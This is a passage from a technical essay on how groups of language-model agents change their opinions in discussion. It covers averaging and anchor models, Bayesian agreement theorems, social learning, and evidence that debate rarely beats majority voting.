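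The connectivity result is also weaker evidence against averaging than it looks. If 10,000 agents receive their first opinions at random and no agent has outsized influence, DeGroot's model predicts a final average close to the initial one on any connected network, so connectivity would explain almost nothing there either. Simulations based on the two smallest language models give stronger evidence against averaging, because groups that began at an average of 0.3 ended in the same place as groups that began at 0.7.

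Stubborn agents also had less effect than averaging implies. Dhayalkar held up to 10% of the simulated agents at 0.95 throughout, which moved the final average by at most 0.15. If the other agents had given half their weight to a random neighbour each round, as in a simple averaging model, the same 10% would have moved the group nearly 80% of the way to 0.95 within the 30 rounds.

### Recovering a hidden anchor

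*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, by Apurba Pokharel and Ram Dantu, sets out a way to estimate an agent's built-in opinion and how strongly it pulls on the agent's answers. The opinion doesn't appear in the transcript, but its pull shows in how the answers change between rounds. In the experiments, three copies of a model were arranged in a ring, and each read its own previous answer and that of the agent before it. Their task was to diagnose a patient from a list of symptoms, choosing among 42 diseases. In every round, each agent named the five diseases it rated most likely and gave them probabilities. The study tested three open-weight models on ten cases, with three runs per case, for a total of 90 runs. Each run had five rounds of revision.

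The update rule has two forces:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + c\,\big(x_{i-1}(t) - x_i(t)\big) + \beta_i\,\big(b_i - x_i(t)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s list of probabilities, $x_{i-1}$ is the list of the agent it reads, and the conformity strength $c$ is how strongly agent $i$ is pulled towards that list. The last term pulls agent $i$ towards its anchor $b_i$ with strength $\beta_i$. The rule reduces to DeGroot's when $\beta_i = 0$, and when $b_i = x_i(0)$ it becomes a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's, in which agents are repeatedly pulled back towards their first opinion.

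Because $b_i$ may lie outside the range of initial opinions, the group's opinions can move outside it too. Suppose three agents all initially give the correct disease a probability of 0.60, and each has an anchor at 0.95 with strength 0.34. Since they agree, the neighbour term is zero, and plain averaging would leave them at 0.60. Under the anchor rule, their probability rises to 0.72, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.91 over five updates. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, three agents who began almost in agreement raised the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.60 to 0.93.

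To recover the anchor, Pokharel and Dantu rewrite the rule in terms of the change from one round to the next:

$$x_i(t+1) - x_i(t) = c\,\big(x_{i-1}(t) - x_i(t)\big) - \beta_i\,x_i(t) + \gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \beta_i b_i.$$

Because the opinions are known in every round and the unknowns $c$, $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ each enter as a multiplier or constant, ordinary least squares can find the values that best reproduce the observed changes. Dividing $\gamma_i$ by $\beta_i$ gives the anchor. If the result is not a valid list of probabilities, a final step adjusts it to the nearest one. When the pull $\beta_i$ is weak, a small error in its estimate can change the anchor a lot. For example, if $\gamma_i$ is 0.03, the anchor is 0.6 when $\beta_i$ is estimated at 0.05 and 1 when it is estimated at 0.03.

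Adding adjustable parameters to a model never worsens its fit to past data, so the researchers also tested how well the models predicted. For each disease, they estimated the parameters from two of the three runs and predicted the opinion changes in the third. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average change, and negative for worse ones.

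| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ on the data used for fitting: DeGroot | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Hidden anchor | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| $R^2$ on held-out runs: DeGroot | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Hidden anchor | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.94 |
| Runs that left the initial range by more than 0.10 | 77% | 23% | 27% |

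The hidden anchor is clearly the most accurate on the data used for fitting, but it improves predictions on new runs only for Llama. For gpt-oss, its squared error is nearly twice that of always predicting the average change. The estimated strength of the pull is almost the same in all three language models, 0.34 to 0.36, but the anchor's position differs. Llama's anchors typically lie 0.33 beyond the range of the first opinions on the correct disease, compared with about 0.10 for the other two. An anchor close to an agent's first opinion has much the same effect as Friedkin and Johnsen's rule.

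Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss follows essentially linear consensus and that Qwen is close to it. This overstates how well the averaging models fit, since they explain only 10–13% of the variation in held-out runs of the two language models. The language models' opinions moved little, so there was less variation to explain, and none of the three rules predicts the movements well.

The positive result thus rests on one model and ten cases of one task. The estimates are also imprecise because each run has only five changes of opinion. For individual agents, the confidence interval for anchor strength includes zero 46% of the time with Llama and 87% of the time with gpt-oss.

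The models report their own opinions, and one that writes 0.40 and 0.25 may be picking plausible round numbers, which need not match how often it would give each answer. Random variation alone can also push a number above the highest of the three starting values. If all 18 probabilities in a run (three agents, six answers each) were independent draws from one distribution, the highest would come after the first round 83% of the time (15/18). It is therefore unsurprising that all three models left the initial range by at least 0.02 in about 75% of runs. The larger departures are common only with Llama, and only they need another explanation. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that reconsidered alone, so the neighbour may have little to do with these departures.

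### How much of this do the classical models already explain?

Other researchers have found the classical models adequate. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe their agents' behaviour as "largely consistent with the FJ model" (Friedkin and Johnsen's). They had five copies of a language model discuss a fictional question, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds, and scored the messages with a program that rates the sentiment of tweets. Of the five language models they tried, only Mistral Large was a poor fit. The agents' estimated pull towards their first opinions was weak, averaging between 0.02 and 0.18 depending on the language model.

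He and colleagues did not test their estimates on new discussions. The Friedkin–Johnsen version has 25 free parameters for a group of five, and a 20-round discussion supplies only 95 changes of opinion to fit. They also report the error without comparing it with how far opinions moved, so the model will seem to fit very well when a group's opinions quickly stop changing. A second study, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), did test predictions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model tracked ten-round discussions reasonably well when fitted to all the rounds, though results varied between language model families, but it was worse at predicting later rounds from earlier ones.

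The choice of topic may explain much of the disagreement with the anchor studies. He and colleagues chose a fictional person, Noah, so that the models' training would have little effect on the discussion. An agent with no built-in opinion of Noah has little reason to diverge from the group.

Probine and colleagues chose climate change, vaccines and gun control, topics on which language models do have opinions. They ran groups of 30 agents from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on several kinds of random network. They converted each post to numbers by comparing it with reference texts for and against the topic. They then fitted eight models with different combinations of mechanisms and tested them on discussions left out of the fitting.

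Adding a constant pull towards one shared opinion made by far the largest difference. It cut the error in the predicted average opinion by 81–88% for Llama and 56–66% for Qwen, though it slightly increased the error for Gemma on climate change. The pull towards an agent's own first opinion never had a weight above 0.04, even though the prompts repeated each agent's assigned stance. Giving extra weight to like-minded neighbours changed the error by a few percent at most.

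For Llama on gun control, the weights that determined an agent's next opinion were 0.67 for its current opinion, 0.29 for the built-in one, 0.04 for its first and only 0.004 for its neighbours' opinions. Neighbours mattered more in most of the other combinations, but in several cases a model with no interaction gave some of the best predictions. Estimating a separate weight for every link in the network barely improved predictions, which supports the narrower version of Dhayalkar's claim. Probine and colleagues caution that the constant pull may also reflect effects of the prompts and of the way they measured opinions.

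### When influence follows competence

The studies so far look for one set of weights to describe a whole series of discussions. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model separately to each question. Five copies of a model answered 700 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, reading one another's answers for five rounds and reporting their probabilities as they went. The researchers repeated this with GPT-5.4 Mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5. An agent's influence varied widely from question to question.

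Whether influence varies from answer to answer affects accuracy. If influence were fixed, a discussion that follows the Friedkin–Johnsen model would only produce a fixed weighted average of the first opinions, known as an ensemble. If it varies, the discussion can act as a mixture of experts, in which a router sets how much each specialist contributes to each answer. In a discussion, the agents' responses to one another set these contributions, without anyone building a router.

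Bause and colleagues derive the condition under which this beats a fixed ensemble. They measure error by the Brier loss, the squared distance between an agent's probabilities and the correct answer. Let $r_j$ be agent $j$'s expected loss on a question, given the group's first opinions. For any weights $a_j$, the loss of the weighted average is

$$\sum_j a_j r_j - D_a,$$

where $D_a$ measures how widely the weighted opinions are spread. Averaging thus benefits from diversity as well as from good agents. If discussion gives agent $j$ the influence $\pi_j$ and the ensemble gives it the fixed weight $\psi_j$, discussion has the lower loss when, on average over questions,

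$$\sum_j (\psi_j - \pi_j)\,r_j > D_\psi - D_\pi.$$

The left side is the gain from moving weight to better agents, and the right side is the diversity lost in doing so.

Suppose two agents answer questions with two options. On each question, one agent gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, but the better agent is not always the same one. Their losses are 0.02 and 0.5. Averaging their probabilities gives the correct answer 0.7, for a loss of 0.18. If both agents always adopt the better agent's opinion after discussion, the loss is 0.02. If they adopt the worse agent's opinion in a fraction $\delta$ of discussions, the average loss is $0.02 + 0.48\delta$, which is below 0.18 only if $\delta$ is less than one third. Discussion adds no correct answers in this example, because the average already favours the right option. Adopting the better agent's opinion would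 add correct answers if several weaker agents shared a mistake and outweighed the better agent in the average.

In the experiments, agents that were confident relative to the others had the most influence, especially if they were also stubborn. Competence was less closely linked to influence, so discussion helps only to the extent that the confident agents are right. The accuracy results were accordingly mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, discussion beat the fitted ensemble in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, by 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, it did so in only 1 of 12. Many of these differences are within the margin of error.

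Some of the variation in influence must be noise, because each question has 25 parameters to fit and only five rounds of data. But a statistical model based mainly on the agents' first opinions explained about 70% of the variation in influence in held-out data, which would not happen if the variation were all noise.

### What an anchor means for truth

With an anchor, a group ends up at the model's built-in opinion, whatever its first opinions were and whether or not the built-in one is true. Copies of one model share any error in the anchor, so adding agents or rounds will not remove it.

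The clearest evidence that anchors reflect training comes from discussions between two agents. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025), pairs of agents argued about 12 statements, starting from every combination of five assigned stances. In most of the six models tested, the two opinions moved towards a common point, usually within one round, and that point was often close to the opinion the model gave when asked alone. The researchers then trained versions of one model, Mixtral, on Telegram messages about climate change, sorted by how far they agreed that it is an important issue. The common point shifted to match the views in the training messages. In the version trained on the strongest disagreement, the point moved to the side of disagreement, which had not happened in the original model.

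An anchor can be a tendency to agree rather than a belief. DolphinMixtral, one of the models that Brockers and colleagues tested, drifted towards agreement on some topics whether it was discussing a statement or its negation. Models with this tendency can unanimously support two claims that contradict each other.

In Dhayalkar's simulations, groups based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims. The four included the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but not the 3-billion-parameter version, so larger size did not prevent this. However, the smaller version was no better at finding the truth, since its real groups also ended below 0.5 on a true claim. Among the models in the diagnosis experiment, Llama made the largest moves beyond its first opinions and had the lowest final accuracy, at 43% against 57% for each of the others. Because this compares different models, it does not show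 that the anchor caused the errors.

A hidden anchor helps when a model's training favours the right answer but its first replies miss it. Dhayalkar recommends measuring a model's drift on known falsehoods before putting copies of it in a group. This test can reveal a general tendency to agree, but it can't show which way the anchor pulls when nobody yet knows the answer.

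## Agents who exchange beliefs and evidence

An ideal reasoner would treat another agent's opinion as evidence of what that agent knows, rather than just averaging it with their own. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Alice and Bob each toss it once in private, and both get heads. Each now gives heads on the next toss a probability of 2/3. If they averaged their opinions, they would stay at 2/3. But if each works out from the other's 2/3 that the other also saw heads, both know of two heads and move to 3/4, which is higher than either of their first opinions.

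### Why ideal reasoners end up agreeing

Alice and Bob are Bayesians in this example. Each starts from a prior, which gives a probability to every possible state of the world. As evidence arrives, they discard the states it rules out and rescale the probabilities of the rest to get their posterior. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two Bayesians have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

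*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how two agents reach agreement through conversation. They take turns announcing their probabilities, and each updates on what the other's announcement reveals. If there are finitely many states, they always end up with the same posterior.

The following example adapts a four-state example of Aumann's to a new setting. A machine has failed from one of four equally likely causes, and the warranty covers causes 1 and 4. Alice has a test that separates causes 1 and 2 from causes 3 and 4. Bob's test shows only whether the cause is 4. Each knows how the other's test works but not its result. The actual cause is 1. Alice and Bob take turns announcing their probability that the warranty applies.

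| Announcement | Causes Alice thinks possible | Causes Bob thinks possible | Causes consistent with all announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Alice: 1/2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Bob: 1/3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Alice: 1/2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Bob learns nothing from Alice's first announcement, because she would say 1/2 whatever her test showed. Bob would have said 1 if he had detected cause 4, so his answer of 1/3 publicly rules out that cause. If Alice's test had pointed to causes 3 and 4, she would now know that the cause was 3 and would say 0. She instead says 1/2 again, so Bob learns that the cause is 1 or 2.

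Before anyone spoke, Alice could work out that Bob's probability was 1/3, and Bob could work out that Alice's was 1/2. They could still disagree because these probabilities were not common knowledge. As far as Bob knew, the cause might have been 3, in which case Alice would not have known whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

The process must stop because each announcement either shortens the list in the last column or leaves it unchanged, and a finite list can shrink only finitely many times. Once an announcement by each agent has left the list unchanged, Alice would announce the same number, $q$, in every state on it. Her evidence divides the list into groups of states that she cannot tell apart. The event has probability $q$ within every group, so it has probability $q$ in the whole list. By the same reasoning, Bob's number also equals the event's probability in the whole list, so it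 is $q$ too. This is essentially Aumann's proof.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of steps, there is a case in which two agents keep repeating conflicting probabilities until the last step, when they agree. They later proved, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), that any finite sequence of announcements could be the start of a conversation between Bayesians, as long as nobody contradicts an agent who has announced 0 or 1. In one of their examples, the agents announce 1/4 four times in a row and then both jump to 3/4. An experimenter can therefore rarely tell whether language models are reasoning badly from the probabilities they announce, without also knowing what evidence each model had.

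### Agreement without the answer

Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Whatever they see, each gives a match a probability of 1/2. They agree at once, and further announcements of their probabilities reveal nothing. If they had shown each other their coins, they would have known the answer.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. If the prior is chosen at random, then with probability 1 a single exchange leads the agents to the posterior they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. For example, if each coin lands heads 51% of the time, Alice says 0.51 when she has heads and 0.49 when she has tails. Bob can infer her coin from her answer, so he knows whether the two match. But this works only if the agents know the prior exactly and report their probabilities precisely. If they round to the nearest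 10%, both say 50% however their coins landed, and neither can infer the other's coin. Language models that report plausible round numbers could easily lose information this way.

### How long agreement takes

Agreement would be of little practical use if it took millions of messages. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, shows that approximate agreement does not. Two Bayesians with a common prior who announce their estimates in turn will be within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after at most

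$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that is 1,000 messages, however much the agents know. The bound is not far from the worst case, since in some problems agents who announce their estimates need almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages.

To see where it comes from, suppose that Alice announces $a$ and Bob updates his estimate to $b$. Bob now has her number as well as his own evidence, so among all the cases in which she would announce $a$, his new estimate averages $a$. It follows that

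$$E[b^2] = E[a^2] + E[(b-a)^2].$$

If the two estimates still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the last term is greater than $\delta\varepsilon^2$, so each such message raises the mean square of the latest estimate by more than that amount. The mean square cannot exceed 1, because estimates lie between 0 and 1. A Bayesian's expected squared error falls by exactly as much as the mean square rises, so the agents become more accurate as they converge.

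The same argument implies that if Bob says something has a 5% chance of happening, and Alice, having heard him, says 90%, she should expect his next estimate to average 90%. A Bayesian also can't predict which way its own opinion will move, because it would already have adjusted for any change it could foresee. From its point of view, its opinion is a martingale, a random process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. Language models with a hidden anchor break this rule because their opinions drift predictably towards the anchor.

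Aaronson's guarantee has two weaknesses. The probability $1-\delta$ is calculated from the agents' shared prior, so it means little if that prior is badly wrong. The agents' reasoning also requires a lot of computation, because a world described by $n$ yes-or-no facts has $2^n$ states. Aaronson gives a method for simulating the agents in time that does not depend on $n$, but the time grows exponentially with $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which is a billion when $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$.

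### Calibration instead of full rationality

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, obtain the same bound from a much weaker assumption. They consider a doctor and a predictive model that discuss a new case every day and learn the outcome at the end of it. Let $p_t$ be the model's prediction in some round on day $t$, $p'_t$ the doctor's prediction just before it, and $y_t$ the outcome. The model is conversation-calibrated if, for every round and every pair of values $v$ and $v'$,

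$$\sum_{t:\;p_t = v,\;p'_t = v'} (p_t - y_t) = 0.$$

For example, on the days when the doctor predicts 0.3 and the model then predicts 0.6, the event must happen 60% of the time. The doctor must meet the same condition in the other rounds. If both do, then over enough days they come within $\varepsilon$ of each other in at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the days. On the days they agree this closely, their final predictions also have a lower squared error than either party's first predictions.

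Neither party needs a prior, and an efficient algorithm can add the required calibration to any predictive model. But somebody must reveal the outcomes, which connect the predictions to the truth. A group of language models answering a single question, with nobody to mark the answers, has no record of outcomes to calibrate against.

Calibration doesn't solve the problem of the two coins either. Agents who say 1/2 every day are perfectly calibrated, because the coins match half the time.

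### When agreement pools the evidence

Whether agents who agree are also accurate depends on how their pieces of evidence interact. In the coin example, seeing Alice's coin doesn't help someone who knows nothing about Bob's coin, but it settles the question for someone who has seen Bob's. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, study the opposite case, in which a piece of evidence helps less if you already have the other piece. If this holds however far the conversation has narrowed the possibilities, Bayesians who nearly agree are also close to the estimate that their pooled evidence supports.

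The theorem guarantees a small error only when the agents agree very closely. If the mean squared gap between their estimates is $4\varepsilon$, it guarantees a mean squared error of at most $10\varepsilon^{1/3}$ relative to the pooled estimate. For it to guarantee a typical error of 0.1, the agents' estimates must typically be within about 0.00006 of each other.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give a broader condition that doesn't require Bayesian agents. It holds if, whenever a rule using both agents' information predicts better than a constant guess, at least one agent has a rule that does so using only its own information. The two coins don't meet this condition, since a joint rule is perfect but neither agent alone can beat 1/2.

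Suppose a joint rule would do better than the agents on the days when they settle on 0.6. Under the condition, one of the agents could also do better on those days on its own. So if each agent already predicts as well as its own information allows on every set of days with the same agreed prediction, no joint rule can improve on their agreement. This is a stronger requirement than calibration, but efficient learning algorithms can meet it for some families of rules.

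Linear rules always satisfy the condition. If a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's measurements correlates with the outcome, then Alice's part of the sum or Bob's part must correlate with it too. The agents therefore do at least as well in the long run as the best linear rule applied to all their measurements. For the coins, the best linear rule always predicts 1/2, so this guarantees only that the agents do at least as well as that constant prediction.

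Collina and colleagues also show that conversation between agents can be necessary. In one of their examples, no way of combining two agents' best individual predictions matches the best joint prediction, even though all three predictions follow linear rules. In that case, a conversation can do better than a vote or an average of the agents' first answers.

Agreement is a poor signal to stop talking. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons et al., 2026) constructs problems, with payoffs of at most 1, in which $b$ well-chosen bits of communication would lead to the best decision. But the agents immediately agree on an action whose payoff is at most $2^{-b/2}$, or about 0.03 for $b = 10$. Waiting until the agreement is certain to last can take longer than sending all the evidence. For such problems, designing what the agents tell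 each other is better than having them repeat their current choices until they match.

### A continuing stream of evidence

In the models so far, agents receive all their evidence before the conversation begins. In non-Bayesian social learning, a model that Ali Jadbabaie, Pooya Molavi, Alvaro Sandroni and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi published in 2012, evidence keeps arriving. In every round, each agent receives a private signal, updates on it by Bayes' rule, and then averages the result with its neighbours' beliefs (Molavi and Jadbabaie, *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, 2011). The averaging is a shortcut, since a full Bayesian would have to work out which signals lay behind each neighbour's belief, and *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks* (2023) notes that this calculation is intractable in general.

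Later versions multiply beliefs instead of adding them. If $\psi_j(\theta)$ is the probability that agent $j$ gives to hypothesis $\theta$ after its private update, agent $i$'s new belief is

$$x_i(\theta) \propto \prod_j \psi_j(\theta)^{w_{ij}}.$$

This is DeGroot's rule applied to logarithms. Let $\ell_j$ be the logarithm of agent $j$'s odds for the true hypothesis against some false one, and let $\lambda_j$ be the amount that its newest signal adds. Then

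$$\ell_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\big(\ell_j(t) + \lambda_j(t+1)\big).$$

The influence-weighted average of the log odds, which plain averaging would leave unchanged, now rises each round by an average of $\sum_j s_j D_j$, where $s_j$ is agent $j$'s influence and $D_j$ is the expected value of $\lambda_j$. If agents interpret their signals correctly, $D_j$ is never negative, and it is zero only when agent $j$'s signals are equally likely under both hypotheses. In a strongly connected group every agent has some influence, so the group converges on the truth as long as each false hypothesis can be distinguished from it by at least one agent, not necessarily the same one each time. The theorem also requires that at least one agent gives some weight to its own belief, that every agent starts by giving the truth a nonzero probability, and that no single signal is conclusive.

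For example, suppose that the truth is X and the alternatives are Y and Z. In each round, Alice gets a reading that is high with probability 0.8 under X or Z, but 0.2 under Y. Bob gets one that is high with probability 0.8 under X or Y, but 0.2 under Z. Alice alone could never tell X from Z, and Bob alone could never tell X from Y. Both start by giving X a probability of 2%, with the rest split equally between Y and Z, and each gives the other's beliefs the same weight as their own. Alice's readings raise her log odds of X against Y by an average of $0.6\ln 4 \approx 0.83$ per round. Bob's readings don't distinguish X from Y, so mixing in his belief halves this to 0.42. Bob's readings likewise favour X over Z, and mixing in Alice's belief halves their effect. At this average pace, X becomes the most probable option after eight rounds and passes 90% after 15. If they had only averaged their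 initial beliefs, X would have stayed at 2%.

A Bayesian who saw both sets of readings would learn twice as fast as the two agents do, and one who saw the readings of $n$ equally influential agents would learn $n$ times as fast as the group.

The two coins remain a problem if the agents exchange only beliefs about whether the coins match, because neither coin alone is evidence for either answer. But suppose that both land heads and the agents exchange beliefs about the four possible pairs. Alice splits her probability between heads–heads and heads–tails, and Bob splits his between heads–heads and tails–heads. Multiplying their beliefs and normalising gives heads–heads a probability of 1, whereas adding them would leave the probability of a match at 1/2. So with more than two possible answers, multiplication can move a belief outside the range of the agents' initial beliefs, even without new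 evidence.

### A test on language models

In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL compared the multiplying version of the model with groups of 12 and 23 copies of gpt-oss-120b. The agents had to identify a film from three candidates, which they initially considered equally likely. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a private descriptive tag, such as "crime" or "romance", and updated its belief, then read its neighbours' beliefs and updated again. In the larger group, some tags were fragments of phrases and a few belonged to the wrong film.

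To predict the agents' beliefs, the researchers needed to know how strongly each tag should count. They showed the language model one tag at a time in a fresh conversation, told it to treat the films as equally likely beforehand, and recorded its probabilities. They put these probabilities into the equations and assumed that agents weight all their neighbours equally. Both groups converged on the right film. The predicted beliefs closely followed the actual ones, and the gap between them did not grow over the 15 rounds.

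This is encouraging, but the experiment favoured the theory. The researchers chose tasks that met its assumptions, and their prompts separated private updating from social updating, as the equations do. No group began with a mistaken belief. *Pulp Fiction* was the right answer both times, so any built-in preference for it would have helped the agents. The study also did not compare the groups with agents that received tags but never communicated, so we cannot tell how much the agents gained from communicating.

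New signals steadily push agents towards the truth in the model, but in most peer discussions no new evidence arrives after the question, so nothing guarantees that push. New evidence is also not enough if agents misread it. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) notes that agents who interpret the same signals through different fixed models can fail to reach the truth. If Alice in the example took high readings as a sign of Y, her evidence would push the pair towards Y as steadily as it previously pushed them towards X, and both she and Bob would become certain of Y.

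Language models may also neglect the evidence they get. In *NormGym* (2026), agents had to work out social norms from their own and others' behaviour and the sanctions that followed. Their beliefs improved at first and then levelled off, although they kept breaking norms and being sanctioned. They learned most from their own violations, less from others' and almost nothing from watching others comply. One agent saw 173 moves that contradicted its belief but changed its mind only after breaking the norm itself.

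## Why discussion may not raise accuracy

Without new evidence, peer discussion can raise accuracy only through how the agents respond to one another's answers. Choi and colleagues prove that if agents respond by counting those answers, discussion does not change any agent's expected accuracy. They use this result to explain why a simple vote often does as well as a discussion.

### Agents who count answers

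The possible answers are numbered so that answer 1 is correct. Each agent has a positive weight $A_k$ for every answer $k$, and the agent's weights add up to $S$. A round of discussion has three steps.

1. The agent draws a list of probabilities, one per answer, from the Dirichlet distribution with weights $A_1, \dots, A_K$. This is a distribution over lists that add up to 1. The average draw gives answer $k$ the probability $A_k/S$, and a larger $S$ keeps the draws closer to that average.
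2. The agent draws its answer using those probabilities. Over both draws together, it answers correctly with probability $p = A_1/S$, which is its belief in the correct answer.
3. The agent reads the latest answers of its neighbours, a group that includes itself, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time that answer appears.

The third step is Bayes' rule for estimating unknown proportions, such as the mix of colours in a bag of balls, from random draws.

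The theorem has one condition: agent $i$'s belief must equal the average belief of the $n$ agents it reads. The expected number of correct answers among those it reads is the sum of their beliefs, which is then $n p_i$. The agent's existing weight on the correct answer is $S p_i$, and its total weight always grows by exactly $n$. Its expected belief in the next round is therefore

$$E[p_i(t+1)] = \frac{S p_i + n p_i}{S + n} = p_i.$$

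So the belief is a martingale. Suppose that an agent has weights of 3 for the truth and 2 for a falsehood, and reads one answer from a peer with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the answer is correct and the weights become 4 to 2. With probability 0.4 it is wrong and they become 3 to 3. The expected belief is

$$0.6 \times \tfrac46 + 0.4 \times \tfrac36 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.$$

Identical agents who all read everyone meet the condition in every round, because they start with the same weights and add the same counts. In other networks the condition can fail. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each with weights of 1 to 1, who read themselves and their two neighbours. If only agent 1 is right in the first round, the beliefs of agents 1, 2 and 4 become 0.4, while agent 3, which doesn't read agent 1, drops to 0.2. Agent 3's neighbours are now more likely to be right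 than it is, so its belief should rise to 0.25 in the next round. But agents 2 and 4 also read agent 3, so their beliefs should each fall to 0.375. The group's average stays at 0.35 because the gain for agent 3 equals the combined loss for agents 2 and 4.

### A flat average and a worse vote

The theorem is about the accuracy of a single agent. The agents' vote can still become less accurate, because they become less independent when they count one another's answers.

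Suppose that five agents each start with weights of 3 to 2 in favor of the correct answer. Their first answers are independent, and the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Each agent then reads all five answers, so they all hold the same belief in the correct answer, $(3+x)/10$, where $x$ is the number of correct first answers. This belief still averages 0.6, but a new vote is right only 66.7% of the time. A first round that happens to raise the shared belief to 0.8 increases the vote's accuracy by 26 percentage points, while one that lowers it to 0.4 reduces accuracy by 37 points.

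The loss is greater if agents speak one at a time. Suppose that they share one set of weights, again starting at 3 to 2, and add each answer as soon as somebody gives it. This is Pólya's urn, in which you draw a ball and put it back with another of the same colour. The first answer can move the shared belief by 0.1, but the hundredth moves it by less than 0.01, so the proportion of correct answers settles down. Where it settles is random, with probability density $12x^2(1-x)$, and early luck largely decides it. The probability that it settles in favour of the truth is

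$$\int_{1/2}^{1} 12x^2(1-x)\,dx = \frac{11}{16} \approx 0.69.$$

By Condorcet's theorem, a large group voting independently would almost certainly be right, but the urn's majority stays wrong 5 times in 16, however many answers it collects. Any two answers from the urn have a correlation of 1/6, so all the answers together are equivalent to fewer than six independent votes. When a large group answers simultaneously rather than in turn, its first round already contains many independent answers, and counting them preserves most of the accuracy of an independent vote.

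### What the experiments show

Choi and colleagues ran discussions among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and separately among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, on seven benchmarks. The table shows the Qwen agents' accuracy on three of those benchmarks when every agent read all the others' responses.

| | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: average agent | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
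| Arithmetic: majority | 0.99 | – | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| School maths problems: average agent | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| School maths problems: majority | 0.94 | – | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Everyday knowledge: average agent | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Everyday knowledge: majority | 0.83 | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

From round 2 onwards, the average agent's accuracy barely changes, as the theorem predicts. But on arithmetic, it drops 27 points when agents first read their peers' responses, where the theorem also predicts no change. The theorem therefore can't fully explain why the majority's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Part of the fall may come from the experiment's limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per response. Batra and colleagues found that this limit cut off 28–50% of the responses of a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, before the final answer.

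Averaged over the seven benchmarks, a vote among Qwen agents scored 0.77, the best form of discussion 0.74 and a single agent 0.72. Discussion beat the vote on some benchmarks, including professional medicine. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and discussion scored within about 1.5 points of each other on all four benchmarks.

The way researchers extract agents' answers can change whether discussion or voting appears more accurate. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to the school maths problems using an earlier debate study's method, discussion appeared to beat the vote by 75% to 67%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a standard format, the vote was more accurate, by 94% to 89%.

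A flat average is also weak evidence for the counting model. It could also occur if agents never changed their minds, or if a group improved on easy questions and got worse on hard ones. In a more direct test on formal logic problems, Choi and colleagues repeated the next round five times from the same starting point. Average accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of its previous value, but this average still combines many questions.

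The model also predicts too much lasting disagreement. Three answers drawn late from the urn that started at 3 to 2 would all match only 40% of the time, but nearly all the divided groups in Batra and colleagues' study became unanimous. Counting agents could agree that often only if they started with almost no weight on any answer, so that the first few answers they read settled their opinion.

### What counting leaves out

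A counting agent treats every answer it reads as new evidence. But from the second round on, its peers' answers partly repeat what it has already counted, so a careful Bayesian would give them less weight.

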